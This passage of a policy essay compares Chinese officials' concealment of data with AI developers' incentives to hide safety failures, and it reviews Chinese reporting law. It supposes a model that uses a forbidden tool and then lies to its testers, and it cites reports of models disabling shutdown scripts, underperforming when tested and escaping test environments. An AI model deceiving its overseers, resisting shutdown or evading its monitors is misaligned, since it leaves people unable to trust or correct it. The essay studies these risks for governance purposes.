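*中央层面整治形式主义为基层减负专项工作机制办公室 中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (Xinhua, 2026), a notice of 6 November, gives more detail about how local governments produce such figures. The city of Cangzhou in Hebei set its counties excessive targets for outside investment and online sales, and checked whether they had met the targets but not whether the numbers were true. Suning county asked local companies to take on shareholders from other provinces just before each assessment, and invented 17 investment projects in this way. One such shareholder paid in 1,000 yuan for a 0.02 per cent stake. In Qing county, officials told online retailers to overstate their sales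 and fabricated payment records. Inspectors examined five of the larger retailers and found false reports at four. The county's reported online sales from January to August were wrong by a factor of more than three.

The same notice covers the Heilongjiang branch of China Post, the state postal company. Its managers set unrealistic targets and ranked local branches monthly and sometimes daily. The branches gave customers discounts on international post but recorded the full price, which added 87.72 million yuan to reported income between 2024 and August 2026. They also relabelled more than 19 million yuan of merchandise sales as express delivery income. The people involved were company employees, not government officials, and excessive sales targets have the same effect on private companies in many countries, so a one-party state is not needed to explain this case. The case suggests that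 managers inside an AI company might also adjust a figure that their superiors rank them by.

### Detected cases and the overall rate

The notices show that falsification has persisted through years of warnings. Hebei and Heilongjiang were among the six provinces told to control it in 2023, and both appear again in November 2026. The notices also show that the centre can find false data quickly when it looks. A public notice in July covered Changtai's figures through the end of May, and inspectors' findings on Qing county's August figures were published by early November.

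Other frauds lasted longer. In May 2024 a district of Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, applied for national bond money to replace gas pipes in 15 housing estates, although it knew the work was already complete. District and city reviewers approved the forged documents, and the project received 39.08 million yuan. In September 2025 the district released 22 million yuan of it after contractors forged supervision records. The public notice came more than two years after the application. Several offices had reviewed the project, but nobody stopped the fraud by inspecting the pipes.

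The levels of government between a county and Beijing have little reason to check the county's figures. A city's sales are the sum of its counties' sales, so a county that overstates its sales also improves the city's results.

The number of notices is not a reliable measure of dishonesty, because one can rise while the other falls. If 100 counties falsify a figure and inspectors catch one in ten, the public hears of ten cases. It also hears of ten if only 20 counties falsify the figure and inspectors catch half. A year with more notices may have had more fraud, more inspections or a leadership keener to publish. The authorities also choose cases that illustrate the lesson of a campaign, and inspectors presumably go first to the places they already suspect. The four false reports among five retailers in Qing county therefore cannot be used to estimate how common false reporting is among retailers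 elsewhere.

Ghanem and Zhang come closer to an overall rate because they tested almost every city that had to report, not only those an inspector chose. Their 55 per cent figure covers one pollutant, one limit and one decade, and counts a city as suspicious whether it seems to have falsified readings for a few days or for hundreds. It does not imply that 55 per cent of Chinese officials would hide an AI failure.

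### Events without a metric

In all these cases superiors had asked for a number, knew when it was due and roughly what to expect, and would have noticed if it was missing. They may not notice when local officials conceal an unexpected event, because they aren't waiting for a report on it. In December 2019, for example, nobody in Beijing was expecting Wuhan to send a monthly case total for a disease that had not yet been named.

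Neither statistical method works well on AI safety failures. An inspector can roughly estimate a factory's output from its electricity use, but no similar figure shows how often a company's models misled their testers. A bunching test needs a limit and many reports, and a developer that hides its only alarming incident leaves nothing to count. Even a hidden epidemic leaves more evidence, because statisticians can later compare a city's deaths with those in a normal year.

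Hiding an event also takes less work than faking a figure. Nanning's fake revenue required the finance department, three companies and repeated transfers, and many people must have known about it. An engineer or manager who wants to hide three odd transcripts may only have to leave them in a folder, and is much less likely to be caught.

Conscience could make people either less or more willing to hide safety problems than to falsify business records. Someone who thinks an inflated sales figure is harmless might refuse to hide a danger to the public. But staying silent about a doubtful test result feels less like lying than forging a payment record does.

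The forensic evidence therefore supports one premise of the argument about AI, that local officials will deceive their superiors when their careers depend on a figure nobody checks. It is much weaker evidence of how they would handle an event nobody had asked about.

A regulator could apply familiar inspection methods to part of the problem by requiring every developer to run the same safety test and report the score. It could then repeat the test on a sample of models and look for reported scores that cluster just above the pass mark. These checks would expose developers who falsified their results, but only for failures the test's designers had thought of.

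## Experiments and natural experiments on monitoring and complaints

A government that distrusts its local data can change who collects it, who sees it or who may complain about it, without changing its political system. Researchers have measured the effects of such changes in China, mostly on pollution. Some ran experiments, choosing at random which cities or companies to treat differently. Others used natural experiments, comparing results just before and just after the government changed its practice on a known date. Both methods provide better evidence of cause than the histories of SARS and Wuhan, where many things changed in the same week.

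### Removing the human reporter

Chinese cities used to report their own air quality, and many seem to have understated readings near the official limit. The central government then installed stations that measured the air automatically and published the results in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared reported PM10 levels before and after each city switched to the automatic stations. Their sample covered 654 stations in 123 cities, and they took the switch dates from news reports, according to the American Economic Association. Changing how pollution is measured should not change actual pollution, so a sudden jump in the reported figure at the switch suggests that the earlier reports were wrong.

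Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed up. If the machines were right, a city with a true reading of 135 had been reporting about 100, leaving out a quarter of its pollution. Greenstone and colleagues found in an earlier version of the paper that underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. Residents searched online for face masks and air filters more often after the switch, which suggests they had believed the old numbers.

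New instruments might read higher than old ones. That alone would not explain why the jump varied with a city's income, though instruments may differ in how they measure very dirty air. The effect of the machines is also hard to separate from that of live publication, which began at the same time.

Accurate readings do not ensure that plants obey the rules. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes a second automatic network, which measures pollution from the chimneys and waste pipes of 24,620 plants that produce more than three-quarters of China's industrial emissions. Outside contractors install the meters, cameras monitor them around the clock, and regulators and the public can see the hourly results. More than a third of the plants still broke a limit in 2019. Before a local environmental bureau can impose a heavy penalty, it has to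 confirm the violation on site, issue a warning and wait a month. Local politicians often tell the bureau not to interfere with production.

The meters also raise many false alarms. Over eight months in 2020, the raw data showed 12,596 violations, but only 5,366 were real. Many of the others came from meters that kept running after a factory had stopped production, when too little gas or water was flowing to give a reliable reading. The researchers needed 12 graduate students to separate the real violations from the false ones.

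In 2016 the central government transferred air-quality data collection from cities to outside operators. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines this reform. A discussant's slides on the paper describe its evidence as a chain from the reform through procurement to renewed underreporting, with collusive ties that formed after the change. Taking data collection away from an official may therefore give that official a reason to win over whoever does it next.

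The closest equivalent for AI would be the automatic test logs suggested earlier. The regulator could count some events, such as the model connecting to a forbidden address or switching off a monitoring tool, almost as easily as it measures sulphur dioxide. Deception is much harder to count, because a log of a false statement does not show whether the model was lying or mistaken.

Greenstone and colleagues could recognise a false figure because everybody agreed on what PM10 was. If two inspectors can read the same transcript and disagree about whether it contains a deception, the regulator has no true count to compare with the company's. Automatic logs would still help by preserving the transcript for later argument. But a company could run its most worrying tests on a computer not connected to the logging system, which would be easier than moving a factory's chimney to avoid a pollution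 monitor.

### Adding a parallel channel

People can complain about a problem even if there is no agreed way to measure it. A villager can write online that an official has illegally sold the village reservoir, even if no ministry collects figures on reservoir sales. Complaints could therefore reveal an AI failure that nobody had thought to define, provided they reach somebody who wants to know about it.

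Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, traced what happened to online complaints in one prefecture, the level of government between a county and a province. The prefecture's Party propaganda department collects these complaints and reports on public opinion to the province. Leaked emails from the department let the researchers see both the complaints it passed on and those it withheld. From January to November 2014, the department listed 1,412 complaints in its internal reports and sent 590 of them, or 42 per cent, to the province.

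| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Sent to the province | Kept back | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture's own government | 17 | 61 | 22% |
| A county where prefecture leaders were born or had worked | 71 | 116 | 38% |
| A county without such ties | 68 | 68 | 50% |

The department sent up 43 per cent of complaints that did not accuse the prefecture itself, and 22 per cent (17 of 78) of those that did. The paper's text gives the second share as 31 per cent, but the regression is consistent with the lower figure. Pan and Chen then controlled for other reasons to hold a complaint back, such as its importance, its reliability and whether the matter was the province's business. An accusation against the prefecture was still 21 percentage points less likely to go up. For counties with ties to the leaders, the difference was 11 points and statistically significant only at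 the 10 per cent level.

The department told the province that people had accused a police chief in one county of torturing suspects, but withheld a complaint that officers in another county had beaten citizens for amusement. Because every complaint it sent up was real, a superior would have had trouble proving that it had done anything wrong. An early-warning system needs complaints that affect a group to be sent up more often, but they were 46 percentage points less likely to be sent up than those affecting one person or household.

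About 84 per cent of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. The province could have found them by searching, but Pan and Chen infer from the department's behaviour that it was not looking. Leaders can therefore remain unaware of information that is publicly available online.

The evidence comes from one email account in one prefecture and excludes telephone calls and meetings. The complaints were unverified accusations. The prefecture's incentives were not unusual, however. Pan and Chen sampled 54 other prefectures and found that in 45 of them, leaders also had more left to gain from promotion than their provincial superiors did. No leaked emails are available to show whether those prefectures filtered complaints too.

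Citizens made the complaints, but these had to pass through a department whose head depended on the prefecture's leaders for promotion. Local newspapers have a similar weakness. *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship* (Zhuang 2022) found that they underreported corruption scandals involving senior officials from their own province, although readers were more interested in those scandals. The underreporting was worse when the official was well connected.

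Outsiders may do better by offering local officials information that helps them. A non-governmental organisation can help clean up badly polluted waterways by sharing its monitoring results with local governments, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality*, a summary of a 2021 study. Those governments were already under orders to clean the waterways, whereas an AI company is under no such order to deal with a kind of failure that its regulator has not yet named.

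Employees and officials usually know more than outside complainants and have more to lose. Under the Qing dynasty, which ended in 1912, senior local officials sent the emperor confidential reports called memorials. *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing* (Miao, Noe and Yan, 2024) uses memorials about natural disasters to study when these officials informed on others. It treats informing as a strategic choice in which an official weighs the risk of retaliation and the profits of collusion, both of which remained even though the reports were confidential.

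Neither the pollution experiments nor the leaked emails test whether rewards or legal protection would lead employees to report problems. The concealment model gives a rough idea of how large a reward would have to be. With the earlier figures, an engineer who doubted whether a problem was real lost 4 by reporting and 2.5 on average by staying silent, so the reward would have to be worth 1.5 on average to make up the difference. If the authority paid only when the problem proved real, and the chance of that was one half, it would have to offer 3. Early warnings would need larger rewards because they are less likely to prove real.

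A staff hotline for AI companies would have to be run by an office independent of the government of the company's home province. The office would need people who can judge a transcript and the power to demand the rest of the file. Anonymity would give limited protection if only three engineers had seen the test. The hotline would also have to accept reports that fit no category, because staff couldn't use a fixed list of recognised incidents to report the first example of a new kind.

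### Raising the chance of exposure

Superiors can also make concealment riskier by checking more often, but checking costs money. Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates*, model a city that decides whether to obey a rule and a central government that decides whether to check. Each tries to anticipate the other, and the chance that the city disobeys settles at

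c / (eδ)

Here c is the cost of checking, δ is the harm that disobedience does to the centre, mainly through public discontent, and e is the share of that harm the centre can recover by enforcing the rule. If δ is 1 and e is 0.5, the city disobeys 40 per cent of the time when checking costs 0.2 and 20 per cent of the time when it costs 0.1.

Harsher punishment has no effect on disobedience in this model. The centre checks just often enough that the city gains nothing by disobeying, so if it doubles the penalty, it halves its checks. The earlier concealment model held the chance of discovery fixed, so a heavier penalty could reduce hiding there. A leadership that relies on fear may inspect less, and the penalty would then achieve less than expected.

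When an NGO does the checking itself, the centre has less checking to do. Anderson and colleagues tested this with the Institute for Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese group that scores cities from 0 to 100 on how well they publish the pollution information that national rules require. Full compliance earns 60 points, and the other 40 are for making the information timely and easy to use. The researchers scored 50 cities that nobody had rated before. They paired cities with similar scores, then published the scores of 25 chosen at random and kept the other 25 secret.

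After a year, the average score had risen from 39.9 to 48.8 in the publicly rated cities and from 39.8 to 41.5 in the others. The rated cities had gained about 7 points more. The gap was still 6.9 points after two years, but that estimate was less certain (p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold).

The researchers picked cities they expected to respond well, so a typical city would probably improve less. But an unrated city improved almost as much if another city in its province had a public rating, so the measured gap between rated and unrated cities understates the effect of the ratings. The scores measure what cities published, and a city can gain points by releasing harmless files. The item closest to reporting failures was the publication of companies' violations. Rated cities pulled ahead on it in the first year, but unrated cities had overtaken them by the second.

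The ratings did not produce a general rise in online discussion or news coverage of pollution, so public anger does not seem to explain the result. Anderson and colleagues think that cities feared their superiors would find them out. The interviews only partly support this. Every official interviewed was receiving orders from their superiors to publish more, but only five of the ten from rated cities had heard of the rating.

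Central inspections have a similar purpose but cost more. A local scholar told the researchers that a higher level of government had carried out only one large inspection of environmental disclosure in two years, because of the expense, and had publicly criticised the worst offices. Scoring one city took the researchers about a week of one person's time.

NGOs can do this work only while the authorities tolerate it. One local government sued the group that had given it a low score, although the provincial environmental bureau encouraged the group to continue. Another bureau asked a group to stop during the annual political meetings. The government also cancelled a plan to have thousands of volunteers test rural drinking water.

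Companies also respond to outside monitoring. *Informal regulation by nongovernmental organizations enhances corporate compliance* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found in a nationwide randomised trial that monitoring by NGOs improved environmental disclosure by heavily polluting, publicly listed companies. Raters could similarly check whether each AI developer had published required test results, but a rule would first have to specify what developers must publish. The pollution index worked because national regulations already listed what a city had to disclose, so raters could check each item.

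Under such a rating, a company that had seen no alarming behaviour would get the same mark as one that had seen some and concealed it. Outside testers could tell the two apart by running their own tests, as foreign testers already do with Chinese models that anyone can download. To test an unreleased model, they would need the company's permission or a state order. A company that knew which test was coming could also train its model to pass it.

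### Making a complaint public

Buntaine and colleagues used the factory meters to compare private complaints with public ones. They first divided all 24,620 plants into groups at random, then checked each day from May to December 2020 for plants that had broken an emission limit. When a plant in the control group, about a seventh of the total, broke a limit, they did nothing. For five-sevenths of the plants, a volunteer complained privately to the local environmental bureau or the company by message, website or telephone. For the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a social media site similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau's account. The volunteers filed 2,941 complaints in all, using much the same wording each time.

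Plants in the control group broke a limit on 0.94 per cent of days. The rate was about 0.71 per cent for plants subject to private complaints, which is 24 per cent lower, and about 0.36 per cent for those subject to public complaints, which is 62 per cent lower. Average concentrations of sulphur dioxide fell by 12.2 per cent in the public complaints group. On a few inspections, the researchers saw that almost all the large plants already owned the equipment they needed to comply, but sometimes switched it off because it used a lot of energy and was expensive to run.

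The regulators already had the pollution data, so all they learned from the complaints was that someone objected. To test whether visibility mattered, the researchers paid a marketing company to add about ten "likes" and "shares" to half of the public posts. The bureau's chance of replying rose from 15.5 per cent to about 21.5 per cent, and evidence of an on-site inspection became nearly 65 per cent more common. Local regulators told the researchers that a protest over pollution could end their careers, which would explain why so few likes and shares had such an effect.

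In some private messages the volunteers threatened to take the matter to a higher level of government, but this made no measurable difference. The superiors could already see the emission readings, so the volunteers could have told them little that was new. The result therefore doesn't show that local officials don't care what their superiors know. An AI company's regulator might react very differently if someone threatened to reveal a failure that Beijing had not heard of.

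Complaints about some plants might have led a bureau to neglect the others. To test for this, the researchers treated 95 per cent of plants in some cities and 70 per cent in others, and found no sign that untreated plants polluted more where complaints were more common. They estimate that complaining publicly about every violation would prevent about 51,000 violations a year. The estimate depends on officials continuing to respond after such complaints become routine.

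Users of a public AI service can complain in the same way, and a regulator worried about public feeling might respond. But each Weibo post in the experiment cited an official reading and a legal limit, and an inspector could confirm the violation with a meter. A user who posts a conversation in which a chatbot seems to lie has no legal limit to cite, and the company can call the apparent lie an ordinary error. If the failure happened inside the company, only its staff can post about it, and they would be releasing confidential material, while the volunteers repeated figures the government had already published. The staff would be in a position closer to that of Li Wenliang in Wuhan, who had told only a private chat group.

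Publicity could even encourage concealment. Public complaints made violations more damaging for the factories, but the factories could not easily hide their violations because the meters were automatic. The researchers looked for missing hours and implausibly low readings and found no increase. An AI developer, by contrast, controls most of the evidence about its own unreleased models. If public anger makes admitting a failure more damaging and the chance of discovery stays the same, the developer has more reason to conceal the next one.

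## What Chinese law requires developers and officials to report

A developer can control the evidence about its own models unless the law compels it to hand that evidence over. Chinese regulators have issued many such requirements, some with deadlines as short as an hour. Nearly all of them apply only after harm has occurred or once a service has users, but an early warning about an AI model usually comes before either.

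Suppose a Chinese company is testing an unreleased model that can operate other software. In three runs out of a thousand, the model uses a tool that the testers had forbidden and then tells them it did not, though the logs show that it did. The model has not accessed any outside system or leaked any data, and the launch is six weeks away. Does Chinese law require anyone to report this to the state?

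### Filing before launch

The main rules on public AI services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC before launch. In practice this covers most chatbots open to the public.

In 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out what the assessment should contain. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, such as subversive content, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate bank of questions that it ought to refuse. These tests concern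 the content a model produces for the public, so a model that lied to its testers about using a tool could still pass them.

The company has to submit its assessment, but the measures don't require it to report anything else its engineers have noticed. The measures do require providers to cooperate with inspections and to explain their training data and algorithms when regulators ask. If regulators haven't asked, a manager who leaves the three transcripts out of the filing probably hasn't broken any rule.

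The 2023 measures also exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public. In a 2025 article in *Science*, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts presented this as a deliberate choice. According to AI Safety in China's summary of the article, regulation focuses on AI service providers and exempts research and releasing models openly, which leaves room for innovation. The group included a lawyer from Alibaba and an employee of DeepSeek, whose companies benefit from the exemption, but it also suggested a more cautious approach to the most advanced models.

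### After an incident

The cybersecurity incident measures of November 2025 have the tightest deadlines. They sort incidents into four grades, and companies must quickly report any that are graded "relatively major", the third most serious grade, or higher. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, an incident reaches that grade if, for example, it exposes the personal information of a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. The company has four hours from discovery to send a preliminary report and 72 hours to send a full one. It must also submit an analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour to send the preliminary report.

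The hypothetical model has caused no loss, so none of these deadlines applies. Even if it had broken out of its test environment and spent ten minutes on another company's server, costing the victim 200,000 yuan, the incident would probably fall into the lowest grade and might not trigger one. Thresholds like these suit data breaches, where the damage grows with the number of records, but the first model to escape from a laboratory may do almost no damage and still be the most important incident a regulator could hear about that year.

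In October 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which ranks above these measures. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring. AI Safety in China interprets it as a policy signal that places no new obligation on developers. Inside Privacy also found no detailed mechanism in it, but expects more specific regulations or standards to follow.

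An older clause in the same law comes closer to the hypothetical case. Since 2017, a provider that discovers a security defect, vulnerability or similar risk in its network product or service has had to repair it, tell users and report it to the authorities, even if no one has been harmed. A regulator could argue that a model which deceives people about its own actions has a security defect. The company could reply that the clause covers products, which have users to inform, and that its model has no users yet. That argument looks much weaker once the model has launched.

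In September 2025, TC260 issued a practice guide on emergency response to AI incidents. The guide covers three types of incident. Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, including instructions for hacking. Data incidents include leaks and poisoned training data. Cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overwhelming a service with traffic. In all three, either the model gives someone something it should not or an attacker does something to the model. A model that conceals its actions from its testers does not fit well into any of these types. According to AI Safety in China, the guide does not mention loss of control.

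The guide grades severity from level 4 (general) to level 1 (especially major) by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. AI-generated misinformation that threatens national security on a large scale would be level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be level 2. An unreleased model has no customers and serves no public function, so it would rate very low on all three criteria, however alarming its behaviour.

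TC260's practice guides are recommendations and carry no fines of their own, although AI Safety in China describes this one as requiring companies to notify regulators of significant incidents. To punish a company for not reporting, a regulator would have to rely on the incident measures or the Cybersecurity Law. The guide also tells companies to monitor their models' inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, form response teams and audit incidents afterwards. This advice may matter more than the notification requirement, because a company that follows it will have records of odd behaviour and several people who have seen them, which makes concealment harder.

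### What officials must pass on

The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, requires local governments to report emergencies to the level above and lets them bypass that level when necessary. It forbids officials to delay, falsify or conceal these reports, instruct others to do so, or obstruct other people's reports. The ban on instructing others fits what happened in Wuhan, where superiors told a hospital when it could report a case.

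These provisions apply to sudden events that cause, or may cause, serious harm to society. The words "may cause" allow for a warning, but three contradictory transcripts from a test are hard to describe as a sudden event. If the company phones the provincial cyberspace office informally and an official there settles the matter without telling Beijing, a superior might later call that poor judgment but would find it hard to call it a breach of the reporting rules.

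### The documents of 2026

Regulators knew about this kind of behaviour by September 2026, when TC260 published the third edition of its main guidance on AI risk under the CAC's direction. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" among the risks of AI models, such as obtaining permissions and resources without authorisation, actively deceiving evaluators, hiding real abilities or refusing a user's instructions. The framework cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately performed worse after recognising a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems. It adds that such behaviour casts doubt on safety evaluations.

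Chinese officials have therefore already imagined the hypothetical case in some detail. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, noticed growing official concern about loss of control. The CAC also drew attention to such risks in early September 2026, according to a headline in AI Safety in China.

The framework describes risks, but it is guidance and does not oblige anyone to report them. A company that ignored any recommendations it makes about reporting would not be breaking the law for that reason alone. In a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a ruler with which regulators can measure companies, which gives it some indirect force. After a serious accident, a company would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen a model deceiving its evaluators when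 the country's main guidance had named that risk.

When officials presented the framework, Li Yangchun, of a state research institute on cyberspace, favoured combining companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that routine specialist testing of safety guardrails, poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components was still missing and urgently needed, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Without such testing, regulators would have little to compare a company's own assessment with.

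The ethics-review measures of April 2026, issued by the industry ministry and nine other bodies, are binding and, unlike most of the other rules, cover laboratory research. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase. A company can pay a service centre to do its reviews, but the same centre may not do both reviews of one project. China Daily (2026) reported that a pilot programme would begin in provincial-level regions that already have national AI pilot zones.

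A committee that meets before a project starts can review only the plan, and nobody can yet know that the model will lie in three runs out of a thousand. China's general rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, also require follow-up reviews, usually at least once a year and every six months for the riskiest projects. An engineer might well report the transcripts during a follow-up review, but the report would go to the company's own committee, whose members may be colleagues of the manager who wants to launch.

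### Which duty applies?

| Rule | What sets off the duty | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does it cover the unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Launching a public service | CAC, through its provincial office | Before launch | Yes, but only the prescribed assessment |
| Incident measures, 2025 | Serious harm to networks, systems or data | Provincial cyberspace office | Four hours | No |
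| Cybersecurity Law, clause on defects | A security defect or similar risk in a product | Users and the authorities | Promptly | Doubtful before launch |
| TC260 emergency guide, 2025 | A significant content, data or cyberattack incident | Regulators | Varies with the incident | Probably not |
| Ethics-review measures, 2026 | Starting an AI project | The company's ethics committee or a service centre | Before the project starts | Yes, but before anyone has seen the behaviour |

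Under these rules, the company has no clear duty to tell the state that its model deceived the testers. Without such a duty, managers who kept quiet would not be defying anyone, and their silence would not count as concealment. This weakens any direct comparison with the hospitals in Wuhan, which had a technical standard and a working portal for reporting unexplained pneumonia.

Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the system in similar terms in an interview with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. Zhang was also a lead drafter of one of the scholars' proposals for a national AI law. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the rules for China's most advanced models do not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and oversight depends mainly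 on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

ChinAI gives only this fragment, and "timely reporting" could mean either a legal obligation or something regulators expect. The second reading fits the rules better, and such an arrangement would work up to a point. A developer that will need the CAC's approval for its next model has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it, and few companies would refuse an official who called to ask about a rumour. The regulator may therefore learn a good deal without a law that requires reporting.

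But an official has to know what to ask. If nobody outside the company has heard of the three transcripts, disclosure depends on the engineer's conscience and the manager's willingness to risk a delay. Researchers' ethics may be strong enough for that, but the arrangement relies on goodwill where the earlier model of concealment suggests that the incentive to conceal is strongest.

China may close the gap with legislation, though probably not soon. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted national AI laws. The latest draft, from Nanjing University in April 2026, would give developers, providers, deployers and users separate obligations. That month, two articles in state media argued that conditions were not ripe for a single AI law, or that a systematic one would be too rigid. In China Daily, Zhang Linghan describes the present approach as "small, fast and targeted" and as a step toward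 a more comprehensive framework. A narrow rule requiring developers to report deceptive behaviour would suit that approach, and regulators already have a precedent for one.

### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

In July 2021 the industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry issued rules on vulnerabilities, the flaws in software and hardware that attackers can exploit. The maker of a product must report a vulnerability in it to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. If the flaw is in another company's component, the maker must also notify that supplier immediately. The rules took effect on 1 September.

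The rules had their first well-known test within three months. On 24 November an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's cloud-computing business, told the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit based in the United States, about a flaw in Log4j. Log4j is a free logging program that developers worldwide had built into their software. The flaw let an attacker take control of a computer by getting it to log a particular line of text. Apache's volunteers prepared a fix, and news of the flaw spread publicly on 9 and 10 December.

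The industry ministry said it had learned of the flaw from other cybersecurity organisations on 9 December, 15 days after Apache learned of it. On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on cyber threats. Alibaba Cloud replied that it had followed normal industry practice in telling Apache, had not recognised early on how serious the flaw was, and had failed to share the information in time.

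Alibaba Cloud lost its standing because it had not told the ministry about the flaw. It had told the people who could repair it and had kept the details from attackers, which was half of what the Chinese rules required. Any security engineer outside China would have thought the company had behaved well. The penalty was mild, since the ministry imposed no fine and the company kept its customers, but every large technology company in China could see that it should report to the ministry first.

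The case is good evidence that the Chinese state can teach private companies to report early. The vulnerability rules require companies to report a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it, and the two-day limit leaves them little time to wait for certainty. Alibaba Cloud was penalized even though it said it had underestimated the flaw. A similar AI rule would require a developer to report that a model had deceived its testers, regardless of how much money anyone had lost.

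The comparison has limits. Thousands of outsiders could examine Log4j, and Apache's repair was bound to become public, so the ministry was certain to find out that Alibaba Cloud had known. The ministry might never learn what a company found while testing its own unreleased model. Engineers can also usually agree on whether a software flaw exists by demonstrating an attack that uses it, but they may argue for weeks about whether a model lied. Finally, the existing rules do not clearly cover the hypothetical case, because a tendency to deceive testers is not an opening that an attacker can exploit.

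Foreign critics object to where the reports go. The rules forbid anyone to publish a vulnerability before a repair is available, unless the maker and the authorities agree. They also forbid giving undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker. But the ministry shares the reports it receives with other state bodies. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), traced the reports to organisations that include a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Intelligence officers could therefore learn of a flaw before the public can protect itself, and would have a clear incentive to use it. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. That inference rests mainly on timing, since the increase came in the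 first full year of the rules.

A similar rule for AI would raise the same suspicion. If a developer reported that an unreleased model can break into other companies' servers, a safety regulator would have reason to hold the model back, but an intelligence service might want to use it. Engineers who feared that use might hesitate to report at all. The ban on informing foreigners could also stop a Chinese developer from warning an American one that a shared training method produces deceptive models, if regulators treated the finding as a vulnerability.

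Governments may have to pass on such warnings themselves. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI stands for super intelligence). The channel imposes no obligations on companies. Chinese officials can only pass on what developers have told them, which gives Beijing one more reason to want early reports.

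### Fines and leniency

The incident measures punish late, missing and false reports, and both the organisation and the people responsible can face penalties. For the most serious violations, the amended Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for an organisation and 1 million for an individual, according to Inside Privacy. A fine of 1 million yuan would frighten most managers, but 10 million is a small sum for a leading AI developer. If reporting an incident meant delaying a launch at a cost of 30 million yuan, the company would lose less money by staying silent and paying the maximum fine, even if it were certain to be caught. The power to suspend a service is a much stronger threat, because a popular chatbot could lose its users to a rival within weeks.

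Under the incident measures, the authorities may reduce or waive a company's liability if it reported on time, had taken reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and limited the damage. China's Administrative Penalty Law also provides for lighter punishment when an offender voluntarily confesses to a violation that officials had not discovered. Both provisions use the same logic as the leniency models discussed earlier.

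The leniency clauses do little for the hypothetical company, which has not violated the incident measures and so faces no penalty to reduce. It fears a postponed launch and closer scrutiny of its next filing, and no clause protects it from either. Regulators could change that by promising, for instance, that a voluntary report of odd behaviour would not by itself hold up an approval, though such a promise would be hard to keep if the report was alarming. Framework 3.0 recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new technology under supervision with some tolerance for error. A company inside one might find it easier to admit that a test had gone badly.

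The leniency clause in the incident measures is also discretionary. A manager with four hours to decide whether to report cannot know whether officials will later judge the company's precautions reasonable. Filing a report to seek leniency gives officials evidence that those precautions failed.

### Secrecy and protection for early reporters

Secrecy law restricts publication far more than it restricts upward reporting. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, now also covers "work secrets", which are matters state bodies handle that are not important enough to be state secrets but could do harm if leaked. An engineer may give the CAC a transcript without breaking the rules on either kind of secret. But officials can then treat their own file on the transcript as secret, and even a cyberspace office in another province may not learn of the problem. Guangdong's secrecy over SARS had much the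 same effect in 2003.

An engineer who goes to a newspaper has even less protection. The transcripts belong to the company, so publishing them could breach the engineer's employment contract and trade secret law. If the model had a military customer, the transcripts might also be state secrets. Tang Ning, an industry representative quoted by 央广网, proposed that trade bodies notify security companies and organisations that use AI of incidents. This would warn other organisations without making the incident public, but only after a company had admitted to it.

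China's health laws now treat people who report problems early more generously than its AI rules do. The revised law on infectious diseases, in force since September 2025, provides for rewards to people who promptly report an outbreak and frees them from liability if investigators find there was none. Early warnings are so rare because the person who gives one may be wrong, and the exemption from liability addresses that problem. A comparable clause for AI would let an engineer report three odd transcripts without having to prove intentional deception by the model.

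The protection covers legal liability, not a doctor's career, and it applies to people who report to the authorities. Li Wenliang wrote to his former classmates, so the new clause would probably not have helped him.

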